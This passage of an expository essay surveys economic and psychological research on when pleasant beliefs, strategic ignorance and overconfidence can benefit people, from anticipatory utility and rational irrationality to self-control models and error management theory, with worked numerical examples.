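Many psychologists and economists think that self-deception would benefit people even if it had no effect on anyone else. A flattering belief may be pleasant in itself, or may help someone persist with a difficult task. These explanations don't assume that listeners can detect lies, and they could explain why the control participants in Munich, who expected no interview, were overconfident.

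They can't easily explain why the prospect of an interview made people more confident. In their follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested other motives, including the pleasure of looking forward to success and the wish to feel less guilty about lying or to seem consistent to the experimenter. They found no evidence for any of these, and some suggestive evidence that people were trying to be persuasive. Audiences could also help explain the controls' overconfidence, since people who often have to impress others might form a habit of overrating themselves and keep it when they are alone.

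## Beliefs held because they are pleasant or flattering

A person who expects good news enjoys the expectation, even if the news turns out to be bad. Economists use the term "anticipatory utility" for the pleasure or distress that people feel now about what they expect later. Good's theorem leaves it out. If beliefs are pleasant or painful in themselves, the utility in the theorem's proof has to be u(a, h, q) instead of u(a, h), where q is the agent's credence. A change in q can then make the agent better off even if it changes nothing else. This effect doesn't depend on whether other people can observe the belief, since nobody else has to react to it.

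### Optimal expectations

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker asked which beliefs would make people happiest over their lives, counting both how they feel about the future and how things turn out. They found that people are usually happiest when they are a little too optimistic.

Suppose a novelist is waiting to hear from a publisher, and the evidence gives her book a 0.3 chance of success. Hope is pleasant, but it also leads her to turn down paid work that she will need if the book fails. If her credence in success is q, let the total value to her be

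0.2q − (q − 0.3)².

The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, and the second is the expected loss from planning around the wrong credence. If her credence is accurate, at 0.3, her total is 0.06. If it is 0.4, she gains 0.02 in pleasure and loses 0.01 through worse plans, so her total rises to 0.07. This is the maximum, because the slope of the formula, 0.2 − 2(q − 0.3), is zero at 0.4. At 0.5 her total is 0.06 again, and any higher credence leaves her worse off than an accurate one.

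A little optimism helps here for much the same reason that a slight visible bias helped the firm in the Cournot game. The harm from a small error grows with the square of the error, while the benefit grows in proportion to it.

The best amount of optimism depends on how much harm planning errors do. If they do ten times as much harm, her best credence is 0.31 and her net gain is only 0.001. If they do a tenth as much, she does best to be certain of success. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, beliefs also become more accurate as mistakes become more harmful.

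Neither the formula nor their model includes disappointment. Suppose each point by which she overestimates her chances later causes half as much disappointment as it gives her pleasure. Her best credence then falls to 0.35. If the disappointment outweighs the pleasure, and low expectations make success a pleasant surprise, she does best to be slightly pessimistic.

The full model covers many periods, but the version with two shows how it works. A person invests in the first period and spends the proceeds in the second. Leaving out a constant that discounts the future, the person's well-being is

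W = ½ [Σₛ qₛ u(cₛ) + Σₛ pₛ u(cₛ)].

Here, s is a possible outcome, qₛ is the person's credence in it, pₛ is its true probability and cₛ is what the person can spend if it happens. The first sum is what the person looks forward to, and the second is what they get on average. The person chooses the investment using qₛ, so a false belief also changes cₛ. Accurate beliefs maximise the second sum, but they are generally best overall only if the first doesn't count. Brunnermeier and Parker think it is inconsistent to assume that people care about the future when they plan but feel nothing about it in the meantime.

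People in this model can misjudge how likely something is, and can even rule out something that could happen, but they can't believe that something impossible might happen. They can't look forward to winning a lottery unless they have a ticket, so a ticket may be worth buying even though it loses money on average.

A pessimistic belief about the world can also be pleasant if the person holding it has bet on a bad outcome. In one example, an asset has a 75 per cent chance of paying 1.2 and otherwise pays 0.4. All the investors start out identical, but in equilibrium 78 per cent of them have a credence of 0.82 in the high payoff and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent have a credence of 0.38 and bet against it. Nobody has the accurate credence of 0.75, and each group enjoys expecting to win its bet.

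Brunnermeier and Parker attribute the optimism to unconscious processes, not choice. They suggest that people start out hopeful and think harder when errors would do them serious harm. As evidence, they point out that weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds make very accurate predictions. The debaters in the previous section fit this account less well, since a larger prize for accuracy didn't remove their bias, though the prize may still have been too small to matter.

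Another assumption of the model is that people act on the same credence that they enjoy. If the novelist could savour the thought of certain success but plan with a credence of 0.3, she would gain 0.2 in pleasure and lose nothing, which is far better than the 0.07 she gets from moderate self-delusion. Daydreaming may give people some of this benefit. The argument for false beliefs is therefore weaker for anyone who can enjoy a hope without basing plans on it.

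Pleasant beliefs can also remove the reason to act if nothing limits them. In an example from *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations*, an agent can reach a target through unpleasant effort, luck or both. An agent free to believe whatever felt best would expect to reach the target by luck alone, so it would make no effort and usually be disappointed. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents don't become this optimistic, because their well-being also depends on actual results.

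### Voters who can afford to be wrong

The novelist does best to be certain of success when errors would do her little harm. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, voters are in a similar position. His *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001) treats irrationality as a good that people consume like any other. The price of a comforting false belief is the material loss the believer can expect from it, and people hold more of these beliefs when the price is low.

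In an encyclopedia entry published with *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Caplan gives the example of a doctor who would like to believe that he operates just as safely when drunk. Acting on this belief would bring lawsuits and drive away patients, so he remains sensible about surgery. But he can vote based on foolish economic ideas without that risk, because his vote almost certainly won't change the result.

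Suppose that restricting imports would make every voter $1,000 worse off, but that each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that it would help. If a voter has a probability p of deciding the election, holding the belief and voting on it is worthwhile when

−$1,000p + $10 > 0,

which is true whenever p is below 1 per cent. In a large election p is far smaller than that. Everyone therefore votes for the restrictions, and everyone ends up $990 worse off.

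Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". Parfit had used the phrase for deliberately making oneself irrational, as the father does by taking the drug. Caplan's idea also differs from the older idea of rational ignorance. If an hour of study would lead someone to vote for a candidate whose policies are worth $100 more to them, the hour is worth only $100 multiplied by p, so they have little reason to study. Someone who is merely ignorant should be unsure of their opinions and have no reason to resist correction. But Caplan observes that voters are often certain about issues they know very little about.

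Voters' errors tend to cancel out when they are random, but not when a comforting belief pushes them in the same direction. If 90 per cent of voters know nothing and toss a coin, each of two candidates gets about 45 per cent of the total vote from them, and the informed 10 per cent decide the election. If a comforting belief instead leads 60 per cent of the uninformed voters to favour the same candidate, that candidate gets 54 per cent of the total vote and wins, even if every informed voter is opposed.

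Caplan's main evidence that voters' errors are systematic is a 1996 survey in which 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans answered the same questions. Their answers differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. 89 per cent of the economists but only 26 per cent of the public attributed that year's rise in oil prices to supply and demand. The public was also more worried about foreign trade and about new technology destroying jobs. Differences in income and political ideology didn't explain the gap. If the economists were right, the public was making systematic mistakes, but the survey doesn't show that people held mistaken beliefs because they found them comforting.

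Critics think ignorance is a sufficient explanation. Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), a reply to Caplan, recalls a conference where economists similarly explained support for foreign aid by saying that it makes people feel good. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* objects that Caplan has no evidence for the emotional motive and portrays voters as knowingly choosing harmful policies. Caplan's book partly answers the objection about knowing choice. In a passage quoted in *Is Your Rationality on Standby?*, he writes that people don't have to see the truth before rejecting it. Their rationality only has to be on "standby", ready for when an error would be dangerous.

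The objection about evidence is stronger, because ignorant people can all make the same mistake if they see the same misleading part of the facts. Anyone can see a factory close because of imports, but few people notice the jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere. An experiment could separate comfort from ignorance by offering people the missing facts for free, or by raising the penalty for error without giving new information. Caplan reports that economics students often learn the standard arguments for an exam without being convinced by them. This suggests that they aren't merely uninformed, but it is a teacher's impression and not a controlled test.

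Murphy (2016), in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality*, argues that people also hold on to irrational beliefs even when they lose something by it, as when they pay extra for local produce or refuse to vaccinate their children. But someone who buys local produce may simply want to support local farmers. The vaccination example is a problem for Caplan's theory if parents understand the danger, because the theory predicts that people will be more careful when a mistake could do serious harm. If parents don't understand the danger, they may be ignorant rather than irrational.

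### Not looking at the harm one does

Some people protect a flattering view of themselves by avoiding information. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) demonstrated this in an experiment. One participant chose between options A and B, which determined how much money the participant and a stranger received. A coin toss had decided which of two versions of the game they were playing.

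| Option | Chooser gets | Stranger gets if interests conflict | Stranger gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 26 per cent took the selfish option, A. Other choosers didn't know which version they were playing, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44 per cent of them chose without looking. Of everyone in this second group whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, 63 per cent took A. Larson and Capra (2009) report in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* that all of those who hadn't looked took A, compared with 25 per cent of those who had.

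These choosers didn't need a distorted belief. Someone who doesn't look thinks the two versions are equally likely, as the evidence supports. The stranger's expected payoff is then $3 under either option, so giving up a dollar to choose B would be pointless. But someone who wanted the stranger to do well would look, and could then make sure the stranger got $5.

Ignorance does benefit someone who would feel obliged to be fair if they knew the facts but would rather have the money. If such a person looks, they choose B when interests conflict and A otherwise, and earn $5.50 on average. If they don't look, they take A and earn $6. On average, not looking gets them 50 cents more and the stranger $2 less. They can also still think of themselves as fair, since they never knowingly took money at the stranger's expense.

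Some people might have ignored the button only to save time or effort. Larson and Capra therefore had choosers open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters couldn't tell who had made which choice. Even so, 53 per cent chose ignorance, and when interests conflicted, the share who took A rose from 22 per cent among informed choosers to 78 per cent. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them passive recipients, so these percentages are imprecise.

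In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, Vu and colleagues found that 40 per cent of participants avoided information that was easy to get. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. According to the British Psychological Society, 8 of the 22 articles in the analysis were unpublished, which should limit any bias towards the striking results that journals may prefer.

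In the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua had figures, the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. Participants look more often when the fair choice costs them less or when the screen reveals the information by default. Some may not look because they aren't paying attention, but inattention can't explain why participants readily click the button when ignorance wouldn't give them an excuse for being selfish.

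People can also use ignorance to be generous. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which some participants avoided information about payoffs to commit themselves to helping others. They describe this kind of ignorance as rare and easily disrupted.

### Avoiding bad news

Other information is unpleasant even if it has no moral implications. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review cases in which people know information is available and would decline it even if it were free. In one experiment, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes virus. Sixteen per cent did so for a second type, which most participants considered more serious. Investors check their accounts less often when the stock market has fallen. In another experiment, some participants who received a discouraging hint about their intelligence or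 attractiveness paid to avoid the full results.

Golman and colleagues describe several motives for avoiding information. People may want to spare themselves anxiety, disappointment or regret about an option they didn't choose. They may prefer not to think about a problem they already suspect. Others have devoted years of effort or a lot of money to a belief, such as a religious doctrine, and don't want to hear that it could be wrong.

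Fear of bad news isn't always a good reason to avoid a test, because the news may also be good. As the previous section explained, an agent that updates correctly can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. If comfort is proportional to credence, expected comfort doesn't change either. Avoiding the test makes sense only if bad news would take away more comfort than good news would add.

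For example, suppose someone has an even chance of having inherited a disease. Their comfort is 100 if they are sure they are healthy, 0 if they are sure they are ill and 70 if they don't know. A test would give them an expected comfort of 50, which is 20 less than if they didn't know. The test is still worth taking if the benefit from better decisions afterwards would be more than 20. Real choices show a similar pattern. In a study that Golman and colleagues cite, between 33 and 47 per cent of people were willing to take a genetic test for an untreatable condition, compared with 80 to 93 per cent if a treatment existed. But this explanation predicts more avoidance than researchers observe, as people sometimes pay for information that they can't use.

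People may also avoid information to stay optimistic. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, don't get tested. They make the same kinds of life decisions as people who have tested negative, and seem too hopeful about their chances. Golman and colleagues suggest that they avoid the test to protect their optimism. However, Brunnermeier and Parker point out that the agents in their model wouldn't do this, even though it might make them happier, because they believe their own optimistic credences and so would expect good news. Someone who avoids the test to protect their hopes probably at least slightly suspects that those hopes are false.

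People can also be wrong about what will make them happy. Golman and colleagues cite a study of patients whose bowel operations had left them needing an external bag. Those who knew this was permanent became happier over the following months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Patients who might later have the operation reversed started out slightly happier but became steadily more miserable. The uncertainty gave them some hope but seems to have kept them from adapting.

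### Who benefits and who pays

The novelist's optimism leaves her 0.01 better off overall if she values pleasant expectations for their own sake, but 0.01 worse off if she cares only about her career and income. Golman and colleagues argue that the pleasure and distress people get from their beliefs are a legitimate part of their welfare. This is plausible, since months of dread are bad for someone even if nothing else goes wrong. But people also want things other than feelings. A mother wants her child to be healthy, and a false belief that the child is well makes her feel better without giving her what she wants. An agent that cared only about outcomes like the child's health would gain nothing from comfort, so this exception to Good's theorem would not apply to it.

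Holding a pleasant belief often harms other people. Someone who avoids an HIV test may infect a partner, and the stranger in the moral wiggle room experiment loses four times as much as the chooser gains. In an article for the History News Network, Caplan compares voters' biased beliefs to pollution. A voter who gave up the comforting belief about imports would lose $10 of satisfaction and still pay almost the whole $1,000, because everyone else would go on voting for the restrictions. Each voter may be right not to make the effort to give up the belief, even though all of them would be better off if everyone did.

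The harm can also fall on the same person later in life. In another of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, people start out overestimating their lifetime income. They spend too much when young and, on average, have to keep cutting back as they get older. Each year they tend to earn less than they expected, but they blame bad luck.

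## Ignorance and overconfidence as tools of self-control

People who overspend when young harm their older selves without meaning to, but someone may also foresee a conflict with a later self and prepare for it. Suppose a graduate student plans on Sunday to write a grant application on Monday. She knows from experience that the work will seem less worthwhile once she has to start it. One way to make sure she does it is to avoid finding out her chances of getting the grant.

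Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. It violates the assumption in Good's theorem that an agent's later self shares its aims.

### Keeping information from a later self

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, showed that people with this problem can gain by not learning something, even when learning is free. For example, the student might lose 3 in effort by writing the application and gain 10 if she wins a grant. Her chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.8. She thinks these are equally likely, and a colleague would tell her which is right if she asked.

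On Sunday, the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so she gives them equal weight. If p is her chance of winning, she wants to apply when 10p is more than 3, which means p is above 0.3. On Monday, the cost is immediate and she gives the grant only half its value, so she applies only when 5p is more than 3, which means p is above 0.6.

If she doesn't ask, her credence in winning is 0.65, so she applies. By Sunday's standards, her expected gain is

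(0.65 × 10) − 3 = 3.5.

If she asks, she applies only when her chance is 0.8, and her expected gain is

0.5 × [(0.8 × 10) − 3] = 2.5.

Asking lowers her expected payoff by 1, because half the time the answer puts her off an application worth 2. If she doesn't ask, her credence of 0.65 still fits her evidence, so her beliefs aren't distorted. She could do just as well with full information if she could commit herself. For example, she could agree to pay a friend 1 on Monday if she hasn't written the application. If her chance is 0.5, applying will seem like a loss of 0.5 on Monday, but that is better than losing 1.

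The plan also requires that she can't find out on Monday, either because the colleague is away or because she has no time. By her standards on Monday, applying without asking is worth 0.25 and asking first is worth 0.5, so she would ask if she could.

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, build on this result to explain why people protect their confidence in their own abilities. In their model, confidence helps by making a person more willing to try, but a person can also try too much. If the student's chance of winning were below 0.3, she would be better off knowing, because applying would be a waste of time even by her standards on Sunday. The table gives her expected gain for several sets of possible chances.

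| Possible chances of winning | If she doesn't ask | If she asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.8, equally likely | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 (one time in four) or 0.8 (three in four) | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 (one time in four) or 0.8 (three in four) | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |

In the last row, her credence is only 0.5 and she won't apply unless she hears good news, so she has good reason to ask. Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person prefers ignorance to stay motivated, so does anyone who starts out more confident, as in the first two rows. But the more confident person may gain less from ignorance, because bad news is less likely.

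In the first row, the student would give up as much as 1 to avoid learning her chances. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain self-handicapping, in which people make their own success less likely. In some experiments, people with fragile confidence chose to take a drug that would impair their performance on an intelligence test. They could then learn little about their ability from a poor score. But people apparently handicap themselves more in public, so part of the motive may be to have an excuse to give others.

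Carrillo and Mariotti's own model is about consuming something pleasant now that may be harmful later, such as cigarettes. A person who thinks smoking is extremely dangerous may abstain. If they learned that the risk was somewhat lower, they might start, even though their earlier self would still want them to abstain. They may therefore stop looking for information before they know the true risk. Carrillo and Mariotti find that every self is better off in equilibria with this kind of ignorance than in one where the person learns everything. Unlike the student on Monday, each of these selves has later selves to restrain.

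Ignorance can also help the self that wants to indulge. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of participants ignored free calorie information. As a result, those most at risk ate significantly more. The information would probably have helped them restrain themselves, and avoiding it gave them an excuse to indulge.

### Forgetting bad news

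People can't always avoid bad news, but they can influence what they remember. They can dwell on praise, keep away from reminders of failure or look for reasons to dismiss a critic. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person can forget bad news but can't invent good news. The later self knows this, so it doesn't assume that having no bad memories means there was no bad news.

Let q be the probability that there was no bad news, and let f be the probability that the person forgets bad news when there is some. By Bayes's rule, someone who remembers no bad news should have a credence of

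r = q / [q + (1 − q)f]

that there really was none.

Suppose the student's colleague gives his opinion without being asked. He criticises her project if her chance of winning is 0.5 and says nothing if it is 0.8. If the two chances are equally likely and she always forgets criticism, r is 0.5. She then puts her chance of winning at 0.65, so she applies and expects to gain 3.5, as she did when she chose not to ask.

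But suppose the colleague criticises three projects in four. If she always forgets the criticism, r is only 0.25 and her credence in winning is 0.575. She therefore never applies, even when the colleague had no criticism, because she can't tell those projects from the ones whose criticism she has forgotten. If she remembered the criticism, she would apply one time in four and expect to gain 1.25.

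She may do this even though honesty would be better. If she trusted her memory on Monday, forgetting a criticism would lead her to make an application worth 2 by Sunday's standards. This tempts her to forget each criticism, so she can't trust her memory. Keeping a written record would help. Charles Darwin made a note at once of any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he was more likely to forget such facts than favourable ones.

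A distorted belief could help her too. Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who only partly allow for their own forgetting. If the student counts only half of it, the formula becomes

r = 0.25 / [0.25 + (0.5 × 0.75)] = 0.4.

Her credence in winning is then 0.62, which is higher than her evidence supports and high enough to make her apply. Her expected gain is 2.75. She could get the same gain with accurate beliefs by agreeing to pay her friend if she doesn't apply, so the distortion helps only because she hasn't committed herself in some other way.

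The size of the ideal distortion depends on how present-biased she is. On Monday she halves future benefits, so doubling her credence, from a true chance of 0.3 to 0.6 for example, would cancel the bias exactly. If she weren't present-biased, doubling her credence would lead her to make applications that weren't worth the effort.

When the difficulty of the task varies, the same person can settle into either honesty or denial. Someone who usually remembers bad news assumes there was none if they can't recall any, so forgetting some could make them badly overconfident, which gives them a reason to remember. Someone who usually forgets already doubts their optimism, so forgetting one more criticism is less risky. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can help people escape from denial by remembering what those people would rather forget.

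Denial helps on average if the self-doubt it creates rarely stops people who have had good news from trying. But honesty is always better if the effort a task takes is equally likely to be anything from zero to a level that would deter even a confident person.

The model also shows that most people can overestimate themselves without making any mistake in reasoning. If students forget all criticism and three in four have received some, each of those three overestimates her chances by 0.075. The fourth underestimates hers by 0.225, so the errors average to zero. So a survey finding that most people are overconfident is not enough to show that they reason badly.

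Sometimes underconfidence helps. A student who thinks she is certain to pass an exam may not study, because extra marks are worth nothing to her. If she dismisses her earlier good grades as luck, she may work harder. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism. Bénabou and Tirole point out that it offers a test of their theory. If people protect their confidence only because it is pleasant or impresses others, they should do so even when it makes them work less.

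### Distrusting one's later judgement

A person may also have reason to avoid information when their later self has the same aims but might draw the wrong conclusion, like the teacher who hides the names on essays. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased either way. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. She can also decline to bet, and she can watch the first toss for free.

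If she doesn't watch, she has nothing to gain from either bet. If she watches and sees heads, her evidence supports a credence of two-thirds in heads on the second toss. The small bet on heads is then worth about $0.33 and the large one −$2. But Ann thinks she might overreact. Suppose, changing Neth's figure slightly, that she might become 95 per cent sure of heads. The large bet would then seem to be worth $1.40 and the small one $0.90, so she would take the large one. If ε is her credence that she will overreact, watching is worth

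(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative when ε is more than 1/7. Above that level, an agent who maximises expected utility has to refuse the free information.

This can be true even if Ann doesn't overreact and is unlikely to. It seems right that rationality can't require anyone to be certain that they will reason correctly in future. As Neth points out, that would mean ruling out a stroke or a drug that impairs reasoning, and AI systems can malfunction too.

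Neth proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, makes free information harmful for some possible decision. For example, suppose the evidence would support a credence of 0.67 in a claim, but the agent might end up at 0.95. If it is then offered a bet on the claim that breaks even at a credence between the two, such as 0.8, it will accept only if it has overreacted. Before seeing the evidence, it therefore expects to lose by taking the bet. The proof assumes that mistakes in updating are unrelated to which act is best. It also doesn't show that information is usually harmful. Ann, for instance, should watch the toss if she thinks she has only a 10 per cent chance of overreacting.

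Ann could avoid the problem by binding herself in advance to make only the small bet, on whichever side comes up first. She would then gain $0.33 on average from watching.

An agent that updates correctly may still pay to avoid free information if it has a set of probabilities instead of exact credences. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed this in 2008. In the paper's own example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

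Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly one-half, so the bet is worth 1. If the agent learns that it is the first urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold any number of black marbles, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. The same is true of the second urn. A cautious agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value will decline the bet in both cases and get nothing. Since it can foresee this, it will pay any amount less than 1 not to find out which urn it is.

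Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless another is better according to every probability in the set. Under this rule, the agent may bet or decline after learning which urn it is. They prove that the rule sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free information but never requires the agent to do so.

Kadane and colleagues left open whether a theory of rational choice must rule out such payments. They said that if it must, the only suitable theory they knew of was expected utility theory with a single set of exact credences that meets certain technical conditions. Neth's result weakens this reason for preferring expected utility theory, because that theory can also require agents to refuse free information when they doubt their own future reasoning.

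### Whether overconfidence improves performance

In these models, confidence can lead people to try, but the effort isn't always worthwhile. Research on self-esteem shows a similar pattern. Bénabou and Tirole cite a review by Leary and Downs, which found that people with high self-esteem do better after an initial failure and are more likely to persevere. They may also keep working on problems that have no solution. These comparisons can't show that confidence improves performance, because confident people may simply be more able.

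Children tend to overestimate how well they will do, as Xia, Poorthuis and Thomaes found across 43 published articles with 4,277 participants in *Children's overestimation of performance across age, task, and historical time*. A 2007 study suggested that this overconfidence helps them learn. The children predicted how many words they would remember from a list, then studied and recalled the words. Over several lists, the most overconfident children improved more, or declined less, than the others.

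In July 2026, Hu, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* that this result was probably a statistical illusion. They first repeated the study with 30 children aged six to eight and found the same pattern. But the highly overconfident group had started with lower scores, and the two groups' later scores didn't differ.

The problem is that the 2007 study measured overconfidence as a child's prediction minus their actual score. Suppose two children each normally remember six words and predict eight. One has a bad first attempt and remembers four, so she counts as highly overconfident. The other has a good first attempt and remembers eight, so he doesn't count as overconfident. If both remember six next time, she seems to have improved by two words and he seems to have got worse by two. Neither child's memory has changed, and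 their confidence has had no effect. Hu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 children whose overconfidence had no effect on learning, and the 2007 method still made it look helpful.

The researchers then changed children's confidence directly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, 64 children wore a device that supposedly measured their memory by recording brain activity. The researchers told half of them, chosen at random, that their memory was excellent and the other half that it was poor. This changed the children's confidence but did not affect how their recall changed over the task. When the researchers analysed the same data by the 2007 method, the supposed advantage came back.

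This removes the main reason for thinking that overconfidence helped the children in the 2007 study. It is weaker evidence against Bénabou and Tirole's theory, in which confidence helps people who would otherwise give up. Children have little opportunity to give up during a short memory task, and an experiment with 64 children could miss a small effect. A better test would raise the confidence of randomly chosen people before a long, tedious project that they were free to abandon, then record who finished and who would have done better to stop.

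## Unequal costs of error and limited capacity

Even someone who always sticks to their plans may benefit from trying things that will probably fail, if failure does little harm and success brings a large benefit. Similarly, it can make sense to run from things that are probably harmless. Manufacturers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast because missing a fire is worse than a false alarm.

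Error management theory applies this reasoning to the mind. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that if one kind of mistake consistently did our ancestors more harm than the opposite kind, natural selection should have biased people towards the less harmful one. In one of their examples, someone sees what could be a snake or a stick. Suppose that nine in ten such objects are sticks, and that ignoring a snake does 50 times as much harm as jumping away from a stick. Jumping is then the better choice even if the evidence is five times as likely to come from a stick as from a snake, which leaves only about a 2 per cent chance of a snake.

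Haselton and Nettle use the theory to explain many known biases. For instance, people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is getting quieter. Preparing too early for something that is approaching usually does less harm than preparing too late.

### The threshold objection

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a missed fire costs 100 and a correct response costs nothing. If p is the chance of fire, ignoring the alarm costs 100p on average and leaving the building costs 1 − p. Leaving is better when

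100p > 1 − p,

which means p is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

An agent with an accurate credence of 0.02 should therefore leave, since the expected cost is 0.98 if it leaves and 2 if it stays. To do this it needs only a low threshold for action, and it can still correctly believe that there is almost certainly no fire.

Now suppose the agent can act only on claims it thinks are more likely true than false. With a credence of 0.02 that there is a fire, it will stay in the building. It would do better to multiply its odds of fire by 100, because this raises 1/101, the credence at which leaving becomes worthwhile, to one-half. Its credence of 0.02 would become about 0.67, and it would leave.

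The inflated belief gives this agent the same result as the lower threshold, but it may lead to bad choices in other decisions. Suppose the agent must also decide whether to jump from a window, where jumping needlessly costs 25 and failing to jump in a fire costs 100. It should jump only if the chance of fire is above 20 per cent, but with its inflated credence of 0.67, it will jump when the real chance is 2 per cent. An agent with accurate credences could use a different threshold for each decision.

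In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that the theory blurs the difference between a false belief and a low threshold for acting, because Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. If wrongly failing to act is z times as bad as wrongly acting, an agent that reliably picks the better option should act whenever the chance that acting is right is above 1/(1 + z). McKay and Efferson imagine a film star who approaches every woman he meets, although he knows that 98 in 100 will turn him down. If rejection hardly bothers him, his behaviour is rational and his beliefs can be accurate.

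A false belief is therefore hard to infer from behaviour. Someone who often acts on a small risk may overestimate its probability, or may think that wrongly ignoring it would be especially harmful. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Wilke and Barrett in which people predicted whether each step of a computerised search would find something. The results were as random as coin tosses, but participants guessed as if they came in streaks. These guesses don't establish a false belief, because every way of guessing earned the same amount on average. Participants had no reason to avoid guessing streaks even if they knew that the results were random.

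According to McKay and Efferson, a distorted belief can be useful if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. Someone who is bound to misjudge when an approaching object will arrive is better off expecting it too early than too late. But an accurate estimate would be better still, since the person could then choose how early to get ready.

*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) suggests why evolution might have produced biased beliefs instead of accurate beliefs and cautious policies. Keeping track of many probabilities and costs is difficult, and a biased belief may need less brainpower or allow a faster response. It may also be easier to evolve from an existing brain, because natural selection can't make a population worse off for many generations to reach a better design. These explanations are plausible, but each needs evidence that the constraint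 exists. Smoke alarm makers don't face these constraints because they can set the alarm's sensitivity directly.

McKay and Dennett accept much of the threshold objection. They point out that people look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure no car is coming, and that these people might well bet there was no car if they had to stake their lives on the answer. They also note that even when a system's false alarms are worth tolerating, they do no good in themselves. A smoke detector that caught every fire without any false alarms would be better.

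"The Evolution of Misbelief" concludes that, of the candidates it examines, only positive illusions are false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own effects. These are flattering beliefs about oneself or one's family, and unrealistic hopes about the future. In one study it cites, men with AIDS who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the men's symptoms and self-rated health. But some men may have accepted death because they were more seriously ill in ways these measures missed. If hope did prolong some men's lives, it did so by changing the course of the illness, which is a different advantage from avoiding the costlier mistake.

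### Overconfidence in contests

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other's strength, by a fixed amount ε. Individuals may also overestimate or underestimate their own strength, and they claim the resource whenever they think they are stronger.

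More successful types become more common over time. Which populations are stable depends on how valuable the resource is compared with what competitors lose by fighting.

| r/c | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overrates their strength by ε |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | Some overrate and others underrate their strength by ε; if ε is small enough, a population with no bias can also be stable |
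| Below 1/3 | Everyone underrates their strength by ε; if ε is moderate, a mix of unbiased and very underconfident individuals can also be stable |

If errors vary in size and follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins when r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfidence wins below that. In both versions, the best amount of bias grows with uncertainty about the rival's strength. Rivals can't see each other's confidence, so overconfidence doesn't work here by frightening them away.

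It helps because the rule for making claims is too cautious when the resource is valuable. Suppose r is 3 and c is 1, and someone has a 40 per cent chance of winning any fight. If the rival has an even chance of making a claim, claiming the resource is worth

(0.5 × 3) + 0.5 × [(0.4 × 3) − 1] = 1.6.

An individual who doesn't claim the resource gets nothing. But an unbiased individual who follows the rule and thinks they are weaker will still leave it alone. The rule doesn't depend on the chance that the rival won't make a claim, or on the values of r and c.

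The threshold objection applies here too. Someone who overrates their own strength by ε will claim the resource unless the rival seems stronger by at least ε. Someone with an accurate view of their own strength could adopt that rule and make the same decisions. Johnson and Fowler show that their overconfident individuals act as if they were weighing expected gains and losses, and suggest that overconfidence may be a simpler way to get this result. Unbiased individuals lose in the model because they have to use a bad rule. *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) criticises explanations of this kind as incomplete, and suggests that a better theory may have to explain how such constraints on decision-making evolved.

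### Seeing only what matters

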